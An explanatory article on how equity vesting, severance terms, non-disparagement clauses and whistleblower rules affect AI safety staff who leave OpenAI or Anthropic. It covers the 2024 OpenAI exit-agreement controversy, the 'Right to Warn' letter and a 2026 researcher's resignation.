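# Severance, equity and whistleblower protection for AI safety staff who leave or are dismissed

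## What do AI safety staff stand to lose when they leave?

AI safety staff at AI companies look for ways their employer's systems could cause serious harm and try to prevent it. Some test models for dangerous abilities before release, some study how to keep models under human control, and some write the rules for when a model may be released. Their best-known employers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Most of this work happens out of public view, so outsiders often learn of a problem only when a staff member reports it, or leaves and talks about it.

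AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares or profits, and people who resign or are dismissed can lose much of it. This drew wide attention in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company. It came up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with none of its equity and warned publicly about AI. What departing staff risk depends on their employment contract, the rules of the share plan, any papers they sign when leaving, and whistleblower law, which protects some people who report wrongdoing.

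### How the pay breaks down

A safety researcher at one of these companies gets a salary, equity and usually a bonus. Salaries are the easiest part for outsiders to see, because US employers have to state them when they seek visas for foreign staff. OpenAI's filings over four quarters listed base pay of $245,000 to $685,000 a year for researchers, according to Inc. Russia. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* notes that OpenAI advertised one senior safety post, Head of Preparedness, at $555,000 plus equity. Bonuses are less regular. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff a one-time bonus, which was worth millions of dollars for a few of them.

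That last detail comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report on figures OpenAI had shown investors. According to the same figures, the company's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, with roughly 4,000 employees. The Journal compared this average with stock-based pay at 18 other large technology companies in the year before each went public, and found OpenAI's about 34 times higher after adjusting for inflation.

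Shares made up about 65% of staff costs at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from the subsidiary's accounts that it had an average of 110 staff and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* splits the total into £87 million of salaries, £168 million of shares and £2.8 million of pensions and benefits.

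These averages combine safety staff with everyone else. Xataka points out that the London office also houses sales, marketing and government-affairs teams, who probably earn a good deal less than the researchers building the leading models. The £168 million is the accounting cost that the company booked for staff shares during the year, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains, and nobody received it in cash. The averages are good evidence that equity outweighs salary at OpenAI, but weak evidence of what any particular safety researcher holds.

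Anthropic's figures are even easier to misread. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026, shortly before its shares began trading in November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied all the shares that staff could receive by the listing price of $83 and divided by 5,300 employees, which gives nearly $44 million each. That amount built up over five years, so it is not comparable to OpenAI's annual $1.5 million. Early employees also tend to hold far more than recent hires, some holders have already left, and the calculation does not subtract what many holders must pay to get their shares.

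### What staff hold, and when it becomes theirs

An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company sets on the day it grants the option. If the exercise price is $3 and the share later trades at $80, the holder gains $77. The option is worth nothing while the share trades below $3. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give an employee a share once they meet certain conditions. The holder pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's staff held options on 1.77 billion shares, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and RSUs covering another 1.03 billion.

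For years, OpenAI's main form of equity was the profit participation unit, a contractual claim on the future profits of its for-profit arm. A non-profit controlled that arm, and there was a limit on what investors could earn from it. The units let employees share in its growth without owning stock. Departing staff stood to lose these units in the 2024 dispute. OpenAI moved to ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025.

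Whatever its form, employees earn equity over time on a vesting schedule, which usually runs for four years at US technology companies. Vested equity belongs to the employee, and unvested equity normally goes back to the company when the person leaves. Most schedules also have a cliff, which is the first vesting date, and someone who leaves before it keeps none of the grant. The cliff usually comes at one year, when the first 25% vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

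Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the end of 2025, about 8.17 million had not vested, consistent with 28 of the 48 months remaining. If he had resigned then, he would normally have forfeited those options, 58% of the grant.

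AI companies have been shortening the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its own from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove the cliff entirely, and Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change between those dates, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI's stated aim was to let new employees take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before their first equity vested, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Walker sees the change mainly as a way to compete for scarce engineers, which seems right, but it also helps new safety researchers who worry about losing their jobs.

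Anthropic's RSUs had two vesting conditions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Employees had to complete a service period, which is four years for most of the awards, and the registration statement for the company's listing had to take effect. Until November 2026, an employee could therefore complete the service period and still hold units that had not fully vested.

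Anthropic's stock options give a rough idea of how much money is at stake. On 30 September 2026, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. If they had all left that day, they would have given up roughly the remaining $46 billion, not counting any RSUs.

Vested equity can still be hard to turn into cash. A private company's shares aren't traded on an exchange, so in practice staff can sell them only when the company arranges a tender offer, in which holders may sell some of their shares. The company sets the terms, including whether former staff may take part. Current and former OpenAI staff reportedly sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service, who could sell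 up to 20% of their holdings and no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a much bigger sale in April 2026, holders sold about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

A stock-market listing removes that dependence only gradually, because staff usually have to accept a lock-up, a contractual limit on selling shares for a period after the listing. Anthropic's lock-up covers both current and former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

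### Resignation, dismissal and severance

Nearly all private-sector workers in the United States, except in Montana, are employed at will, which means that either side may end the job at any time, for any lawful reason, without notice. US law generally leaves severance, the money or benefits that an employer pays when a job ends, to the employer and employee. The closest thing to a federal rule requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closures, or to pay workers for the notice they didn't get. That rule doesn't cover the dismissal of a single researcher. Britain is a little more generous, giving employees a legal right to notice and, after two years' service, to redundancy pay. The formula caps the weekly wage it counts, so the payment is small compared with an AI company's salaries.

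An American employer therefore owes severance only if it has promised it in a contract or a company plan. Executives tend to negotiate such promises. A second article in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* coverage lists Rao's: 12 months of salary, payments for health cover and some extra vesting. He gets these if the company dismisses him without cause or if he resigns for good reason. The contract defines which misconduct counts as cause and which changes, such as a pay cut, count as good reason. A separate term speeds up his vesting if the company changes hands. His salary has been $1.25 million since February 2026, so the cash part alone is worth that much. Researchers in less senior jobs seldom have similar promises in writing.

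Definitions of cause vary. They nearly always include fraud, theft and serious crime, and often a material breach of company policy or of a confidentiality agreement. A safety researcher who sends internal test results to a journalist to warn the public may therefore give the employer grounds for a dismissal that cancels any severance. The employer decides first whether there was cause, and the employee has to contest that decision afterwards.

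The table shows what usually happens to each part of a departing employee's pay. Individual contracts and share plans can differ from any row.

| | Resignation | Dismissal without cause | Dismissal for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Employer owes it up to the last day | Same | Same |
| Bonus | Usually lost if the payment date is still to come | Often lost, though a severance offer may include some of it | Lost, and the employer may want a signing bonus back |
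| Vested equity | Employee keeps it, but options come with a deadline | Same | Employee usually keeps shares; unused options often lapse at once |
| Unvested equity | Lost | Lost, unless a contract or severance offer adds vesting | Lost |
| Severance | None, unless a good-reason term applies | Only under a contract, plan or offer | None |

Staff who leave can lose stock options that have already vested. Many plans give them about 90 days to exercise these options before they expire, though some companies allow much longer. Someone with 100,000 vested options with a $3 exercise price would have to pay $300,000 in that time, and may also owe tax on the paper gain, for shares they might not be able to sell for years. A person who can't afford this can lose the equity even if no one at the company wishes them ill.

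Employers often offer severance they don't owe, mainly in exchange for a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over matters up to the date of signing. A few months' pay is a cheap way for a company to rule out a lawsuit after an awkward dismissal. But the employer has to offer something the employee isn't already owed. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an employer may not withhold wages already due until the employee signs a release.

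The same papers usually restate the confidentiality agreement, a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information, and may add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The two cover different speech. Suppose a former researcher writes: "The company released its last model before it published the safety report, and I think that was reckless." Anyone can look up the two dates, so the sentence doesn't breach the confidentiality agreement. But it criticises the company, so it breaches a non-disparagement clause, even though the facts in it are true and public. A confidentiality agreement alone leaves a former employee free to criticise the company using public facts, which is most of what a critic needs, but a non-disparagement clause takes that freedom away. OpenAI at first made one departing researcher's equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on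 such a clause, as the law student Ben Gantt notes of Daniel Kokotajlo's case on the labour-law blog OnLabor.

### A worked example

An invented safety researcher has a salary of $300,000, towards the low end of OpenAI's range, and a grant of RSUs worth $4 million. The grant vests over 48 months, with the first six months' worth vesting together at a six-month cliff and the rest vesting monthly. Each month of service is worth $83,333 in equity and $25,000 in salary. The last two columns show the same grant under the two other cliffs that AI companies have used. All figures are before tax and assume a flat share price.

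| Researcher leaves at | Keeps | Forfeits | Would keep with no cliff | Would keep with a twelve-month cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | $0 | $4,000,000 | $333,333 | $0 |
| Month 6 | $500,000 | $3,500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Month 18 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

If the company dismisses the researcher and offers three months' salary as severance, that comes to $75,000, less than a single month of vesting.

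Three different pressures are at work in these numbers, and they act on people at different times.

One pressure is the fear of losing what is already earned, which at month 18 is $1.5 million. On ordinary terms, the researcher keeps this money after leaving, whatever they say. It is at risk if a contract lets the company take vested equity back (a clawback), if the deadline to exercise options passes, or if the company can exclude former employees from the only share sales available. This is the pressure that can continue after someone leaves, possibly for years, and it mostly affects what they say then.

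The fear of losing unvested equity, by contrast, affects people only while they are still employed, because once they leave they have nothing left to forfeit. It affects whether they stay and whether they raise a concern that might get them dismissed. At month 18, the researcher has $2.5 million in unvested equity to lose. The fear is strongest just before a vesting cliff. At month 4, the researcher has earned no equity, but staying two more months would bring $500,000, which is three times the normal rate for two months.

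Coxon left Anthropic after four months and told Axios that the company's stock vests only after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He made his lack of equity part of his case, saying that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, to fall back on. Mills also mentions earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of service, when their stock had presumably vested.

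Unvested equity is arguably not a loss in itself, because the $2.5 million is pay for 30 months of work that the researcher now won't do. The loss then depends on what the next job pays, and a rival lab may pay just as well. In 2025 Meta was offering top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But a safety researcher who leaves out of worry about the whole industry may not want to work for a rival, and universities, charities and government bodies have no comparable equity to give, so that researcher does lose most of the $2.5 million.

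A rising share price also weakens the objection, because the number of units is fixed at the start and a new employer's offer may not keep up with their growing value. Anthropic's shares rose from $25.91 in the April tender offer to $83 at the listing, a price that Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* confirms. If the hypothetical grant had grown by the same factor, an employee leaving at month 18 would forfeit about $8 million.

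The last pressure is the loss of income while out of work. The researcher in the example would lose $25,000 a month, plus health insurance if the employer was providing it. Three months' severance would replace the pay for only the first three months. The researcher's $1.5 million of vested stock is worth far more, but because the company is private, the stock may not produce any cash for rent until the next tender offer. The pressure is heaviest on people early in their careers who have not yet sold any shares, and on foreign staff. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

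## How did exit agreements tie earned shares to silence?

Staff usually keep their vested equity when they leave a company. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI's contracts let the company cancel a departing employee's vested profit units unless they signed an exit agreement that included a promise never to criticise OpenAI.

The arrangement became public on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox. She had seen the agreement and wrote that even acknowledging its existence would violate it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted that passage on his blog. OpenAI withdrew the clause six days after the article appeared. By then Vox had published some of the underlying documents, so outsiders can follow the process clause by clause.

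### What departing staff had to sign

Staff held their profit units through Aestas, a holding company that OpenAI managed. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't sign, their units dropped to zero as of the day they left, and they had to return anything the units had paid out since then.

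| What OpenAI could do | When it could do it | What the former employee would have |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all the units | If the person did not sign an acceptable release within 60 days | Nothing |
| Remove the holder and cancel all the units | If OpenAI decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would materially harm its interests, or if it had cause | Nothing |
| Buy the units back, or make the person sell them | At any time, at its sole discretion | Fair market value in cash |
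| Leave the person out of a tender offer, or limit how much they could sell | Whenever it organised or approved one | Units without a buyer |

Signing a release protected the employee only against cancellation for failing to sign. The other powers remained.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed this agreement for the company that managed Aestas and, under a power of attorney, for the existing members, so it could bind staff who had never signed it themselves. Employees' individual grant agreements apparently contained the same demand for a release, since OpenAI's exit letters cite them.

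In one of these letters, OpenAI (2024) confirmed an employee's resignation, stopped further vesting and required the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. The release was a separate document with 25 numbered paragraphs. It went a good deal further than a promise not to sue, which is probably about all an employee would have expected if they had noticed the phrase "general release" when they joined.

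The employee could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" meant to harm OpenAI's reputation, and the clause had no end date. They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people passed the terms on. A journalist who asked former staff whether they had promised not to criticise OpenAI could therefore expect no answer.

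If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the units and its legal costs. An employee who signed could therefore still lose the units over a critical interview years later. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. In return for signing, the employee got only to keep the vested units, which they had already earned.

The employee also had only seven days to accept the offer, and Vox found the same deadline in two cases it reviewed. The Aestas rules allowed 60 days for signing, but anyone who needed more than a week to find a lawyer had to ask OpenAI for a new copy, which might not arrive in time.

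Under the release, former staff could still file charges with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations. But they gave up the right to criticise OpenAI to anyone else, including journalists and fellow researchers.

### Refusing to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He refused to sign the exit agreement. His units were worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt, and Kokotajlo estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. When he refused, he didn't know that OpenAI would later let everyone keep their units.

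Refusing left him free to give his opinion, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first, a remark that appears in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The remark reveals no secrets, but it would probably have breached the non-disparagement clause.

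According to Vox's second article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, most former employees gave in, but one turned down the first agreement OpenAI sent him and went to a lawyer. The company then stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

### The company's denial

Altman responded the day after Piper's first article in a public post, which Pixel Envy quotes in part. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

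The claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity seems to be true. CNBC later interviewed several former employees and saw exit agreements and internal messages, and its report describes no case in which OpenAI cancelled vested equity.

His claim not to have known is weaker. Vox's documents included papers signed by Altman and other senior executives, which Gizmodo took as a sign that he did know. The 2023 agreement doesn't settle the question, because the release clause is on about its 51st page and chief executives sign many long documents without studying every clause. But the clause hadn't been forgotten, because even if Altman was unaware of the threat, people close to him were putting their names to it. The exit letter had a signature block for Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and the release had one for Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer.

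OpenAI's threat to cancel units could keep departing staff quiet even if the company never cancelled any. If everyone who leaves signs and stays quiet, the company has no reason to cancel units, and its record looks the same as that of a company that would never do so.

Suppose a former employee has $1.7 million in units and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would cancel them over a critical article. Publishing the article then has an expected cost of $170,000, and the former employee gets little or nothing for writing it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is still $17,000. These figures probably understate the deterrent for someone whose units are most of their wealth, because losing nearly everything is worse than the expected cost suggests.

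The secrecy clause made the threat more effective. Former staff couldn't warn colleagues who were about to leave, so each person was likely to see the terms for the first time with a week to decide. The clause also misled outsiders. If a former OpenAI researcher went on to advise a government about AI and said nothing critical about the company, officials couldn't tell whether the researcher had no criticism or was contractually barred from voicing it.

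### The withdrawal of 23 May 2024

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. This covered the units of Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. OpenAI also promised not to enforce clauses against disparaging the company or recruiting its staff, and to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, according to CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the company had caused.

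The release excluded only mutual non-disparagement clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. A person who negotiated such a clause may want to keep OpenAI's promise in force, but OpenAI could presumably have released the employee and still honoured it. Mutual clauses also tend to be negotiated by senior people, who are likely to know the most about how a company handles risk. Bloomberg described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

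It is hard to tell how much silence the clause had caused. Before her first article, Piper found that no former OpenAI employees were talking, and the clause is an obvious explanation. But most of the people who received the message of 23 May made no public comment at the time either. Some probably had no complaint or didn't want to join a public row. Others had reason to stay careful because they still held units they could sell only with OpenAI's permission.

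### Who was allowed to sell

OpenAI told departing staff in its exit papers that anyone who didn't sign would be ineligible for future tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Those who did sign had to comply with all company policies, and OpenAI decided whether they had. Staff had no other realistic way to turn their units into cash, so being shut out could hurt them almost as much as losing the units, and OpenAI could still have said it had never taken anyone's equity.

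In late May, a former employee emailed the company to ask whether, and when, it would ever exclude current or former staff from a tender offer. He had received no answer by 11 June, when CNBC published its article.

Former staff already had worse terms than current staff for selling their units. OpenAI had held three rounds of sales since 2021, and former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI hoped to hold about one round a year. At that pace, with the same limits and a constant price, a former employee would need about five years to sell as many units as a current employee could sell in one round.

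Former staff who had joined competitors sold their shares separately, in direct deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved. This could easily affect safety researchers, since many of the jobs that use their skills are at rival AI companies.

OpenAI said that dealing with current staff first avoided delays and showed how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for everyone else. It said it handled people at competitors separately because the law required it to give every seller in a tender offer the same information, which in the past had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. These reasons plausibly explain the timing and the separate deals, and a shortage of buyers might even justify a lower cap on sales. But they don't explain why a person who refused to sign a release should be unable to sell at all.

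OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. That suggests it hadn't used the exclusion, but the statement doesn't cover how much people could sell or when, and "eligible" leaves room for exceptions. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing hardball but was far from alone, because private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their shares. He is probably right about the industry, but the rules attracted more criticism at OpenAI because the company had just admitted to linking equity to silence.

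Some former employees also worried that OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The Aestas agreement let the company buy units back at fair market value, and staff had sent the US tax authority a form that put the fair market value of each grant at $0. This fear was probably exaggerated. A profit unit typically gives its holder a share only of growth after the grant, so a starting value of zero is normal and doesn't determine the buyback price years later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

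A former employee forced to sell at a fair price could still miss out on large gains. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in mid-2024, and in August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a planned employee share sale that would value it at $500 billion. If OpenAI had bought back someone's units in 2024, that person would have missed a roughly sixfold rise in the company's value, though each unit would have risen less because OpenAI issued new equity in the meantime.

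In June 2024, OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit in a document it shared with holders, according to CNBC (2024). Current staff would still go first if people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy. OpenAI also walked back a provision that had worried some holders, CNBC reported. This was probably its power to buy back units.

OpenAI seems to have kept to the new rules. Fortune (2024) reported that a tender offer in late 2024 involved about 400 current and former staff under the looser terms. It added that the offer might even allow Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. The share sale OpenAI completed in October 2025 was also open to former staff.

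### The "Right to Warn" letter

Former staff who could now criticize their old employer still had to keep its confidential information secret. OpenAI's 2024 release defined that information to include policies, operational procedures and staffing, so it could cover most of what a safety researcher had seen at work. OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak.

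On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They argued that, until governments supervise AI companies properly, staff are among the few people who can hold those companies to account. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

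They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
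- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle covers the tender offers as well as cancellation, since refusing to let a critic sell shares interferes with a vested benefit. It would require little of a company, because it protects criticism but not the disclosure of confidential information. The last principle would require much more, because a company would have to accept that an employee might publish its internal information and would personally judge whether other channels had failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. People could still disagree about what counts as adequate.

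All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Five of the seven former employees, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, gave their names. Thirteen signatories are too few to prove anything, but we would expect this split if people with unvested equity and a job to lose are more cautious than people who have already left.

The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain this, which is plausible given the confidentiality terms. The lack of detail also made the letter less useful to the public, who learned that some insiders were worried but not much about what they had seen.

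### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained formally to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. The SEC forbids companies from impeding reports to it. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, the whistleblowers urged the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce its rules, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

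The exit release only partly supports the complaint. The release expressly allowed former staff to give information to any federal agency, so on its face it didn't stop them from going to the SEC. But it required them to give up any money from claims an agency pursued on their behalf and to release their own claims over whistleblowing, both of which made reporting less attractive. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for years, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage people from speaking up and from seeking the compensation they were due.

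The complaint also went beyond exit papers. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August about OpenAI's employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked it for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. If staff did need permission, that would be more serious than anything in the exit release, because an employee who has to ask the employer first can't report in confidence. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known.

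### Anthropic's severance agreements

OpenAI's reversal led people to ask what other AI companies had done. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, alleged there that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, replied that he had signed one.

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after working there for six months. He received a cash payment for signing and had no equity for the company to threaten. The non-disparagement clause was mutual and allowed disclosures protected by British whistleblower law. A second clause required both sides to keep the agreement's terms and existence confidential. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thought unusual and to the company's credit.

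He could have refused and lost only the payment. But he wrote that he hadn't seriously considered refusing, and that in hindsight he had undervalued being able to speak freely. So a company can get a promise of silence with a modest payment, without threatening anyone's savings, particularly if the person has no criticism in mind when they sign and doesn't think much about what they may want to say later.

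Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (2024) wrote in *Hey all, Anthropic cofounder here* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in the company's severance agreements and had also appeared in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never linked the clauses to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement clause was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

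The invented researcher from the worked example, leaving after 18 months, has $1.5 million in vested equity and might get $75,000 in severance. Refusing to sign OpenAI's old terms would put the $1.5 million at risk, which is 20 times the severance the researcher would lose by refusing an agreement like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's account of the secrecy was less convincing. McCandlish said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A reply in the *Hey all, Anthropic cofounder here* thread called this false and said the agreements had plainly required silence. Nanda's contract supports the reply, since it required both parties to keep the agreement's existence confidential. McCandlish then clarified that everyone could now discuss their non-disparagement agreements, even if a non-disclosure clause had previously stopped them, and that Anthropic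 would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that Anthropic dropped the secret clauses only after people had criticised OpenAI's. The timing is consistent with this. Anthropic began its changes nine days after OpenAI's reversal and explained them publicly only after Habryka's post. Anthropic may still have changed its mind sincerely, but the episode suggests that bad publicity for one company can change contracts at another.

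### Where the policies stand in late 2026

OpenAI's commitments of May and June 2024 still appear to be in force. It doesn't put non-disparagement clauses in its standard exit papers, it has promised not to cancel vested equity, and former staff can take part in its share sales. It has since replaced the profit units with ordinary shares, and it is unclear whether the newer share plan lets it buy back former employees' shares.

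OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, gives AI safety concerns their own category and lists retaliation as a kind of misconduct that staff should report. Employees can use an anonymous reporting line, which OpenAI set up in April 2024, or go to agencies such as the SEC. Current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. A former researcher can therefore call OpenAI reckless, but can't normally publish the internal evidence. The policy meets the letter's demand about criticism but doesn't fully meet its demand about confidential information.

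In October 2024, Anthropic wrote its promise from earlier that year into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its main safety commitments. Under the policy, the company may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause can't stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from saying that the clause exists. It is less clear whether the same wording applies in late 2026. In 2024, OpenAI released everyone from clauses that weren't mutual, but Anthropic did not release everyone from its older clauses. Nanda asked to be released from his and Anthropic agreed, though he warned others that he couldn't guarantee they would get the same answer.

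## How do unvested shares and selling limits affect decisions to leave?

Even when a company promises never to cancel earned shares, staff who leave lose whatever hasn't vested and may wait months or years to sell what they keep. Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026. Anthropic listed on the stock market ten weeks later, and its filings give a rough measure of what his colleagues would have lost if they had also left.

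### What Coxon gave up

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the post a day earlier and reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His job was therefore to build models rather than check their safety, but his case still bears on safety staff, who presumably get the same kinds of equity on similar schedules.

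"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to get there first because they trusted no rival to behave as well. He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, and he told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would cut corners later, under pressure. He needed no confidential documents to give this warning, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have done little to prevent it.

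The size of his grant isn't public. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his six-month cliff, so none of it vested. Without the cliff, he would have kept about 8% of a four-year grant (four of 48 months). He would have forfeited the other 92% at any company with a four-year schedule, so the cliff explains only a small part of what he lost. If he had stayed two more months, he would have earned an eighth of the grant.

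The timing made that eighth unusually attractive. His cliff would have come in early November, less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. When he resigned, Anthropic reportedly hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he could expect a market for his shares soon.

### Why people had more reason to believe him

When AI companies warn that their products are dangerous, people often suspect them of advertising, because a technology powerful enough to kill everyone may also appeal to investors. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", which would have been harder to argue if he had still held Anthropic shares.

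Giving up money to speak is evidence of sincerity because people are less likely to do it if they don't believe what they are saying. Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers would give a warning like his, and that half of them believe it and half are exaggerating. If one in five believers would forfeit a large grant to speak, but only one in fifty exaggerators would, then 100 believers and 10 exaggerators resign. An observer who was 50% confident that a researcher was sincere should be about 91% confident after that researcher resigns. These numbers are invented, and the real evidence could be weaker, because a post that reaches more than 100 million people overnight may also bring its author some rewards.

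Coxon had seen how two leading companies train their models, which is the reason to think his warning might be right. He would have known just as much if he had waited for his shares. Leaving without waiting for them doesn't make the warning true, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Coxon could still gain from a higher valuation of OpenAI through his remaining equity there. If he spent about 32 months at the company and his first grant vested over four years, he would have owned roughly two-thirds of it when he left. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. He attacked both companies and was, if anything, harder on OpenAI, which doesn't fit very well with a financial motive to damage its main rival. Under OpenAI's exit terms from before May 2024, the same post could have put that equity at risk.

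### The people who stayed

Coxon's resignation is equally compatible with three explanations of why other Anthropic employees stayed: many privately agreed with him but stayed for the money, most disagreed with him, or most agreed but thought they could do more good from inside.

At least two of them agreed in public. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Both men had jobs, and presumably a good deal of equity, to lose.

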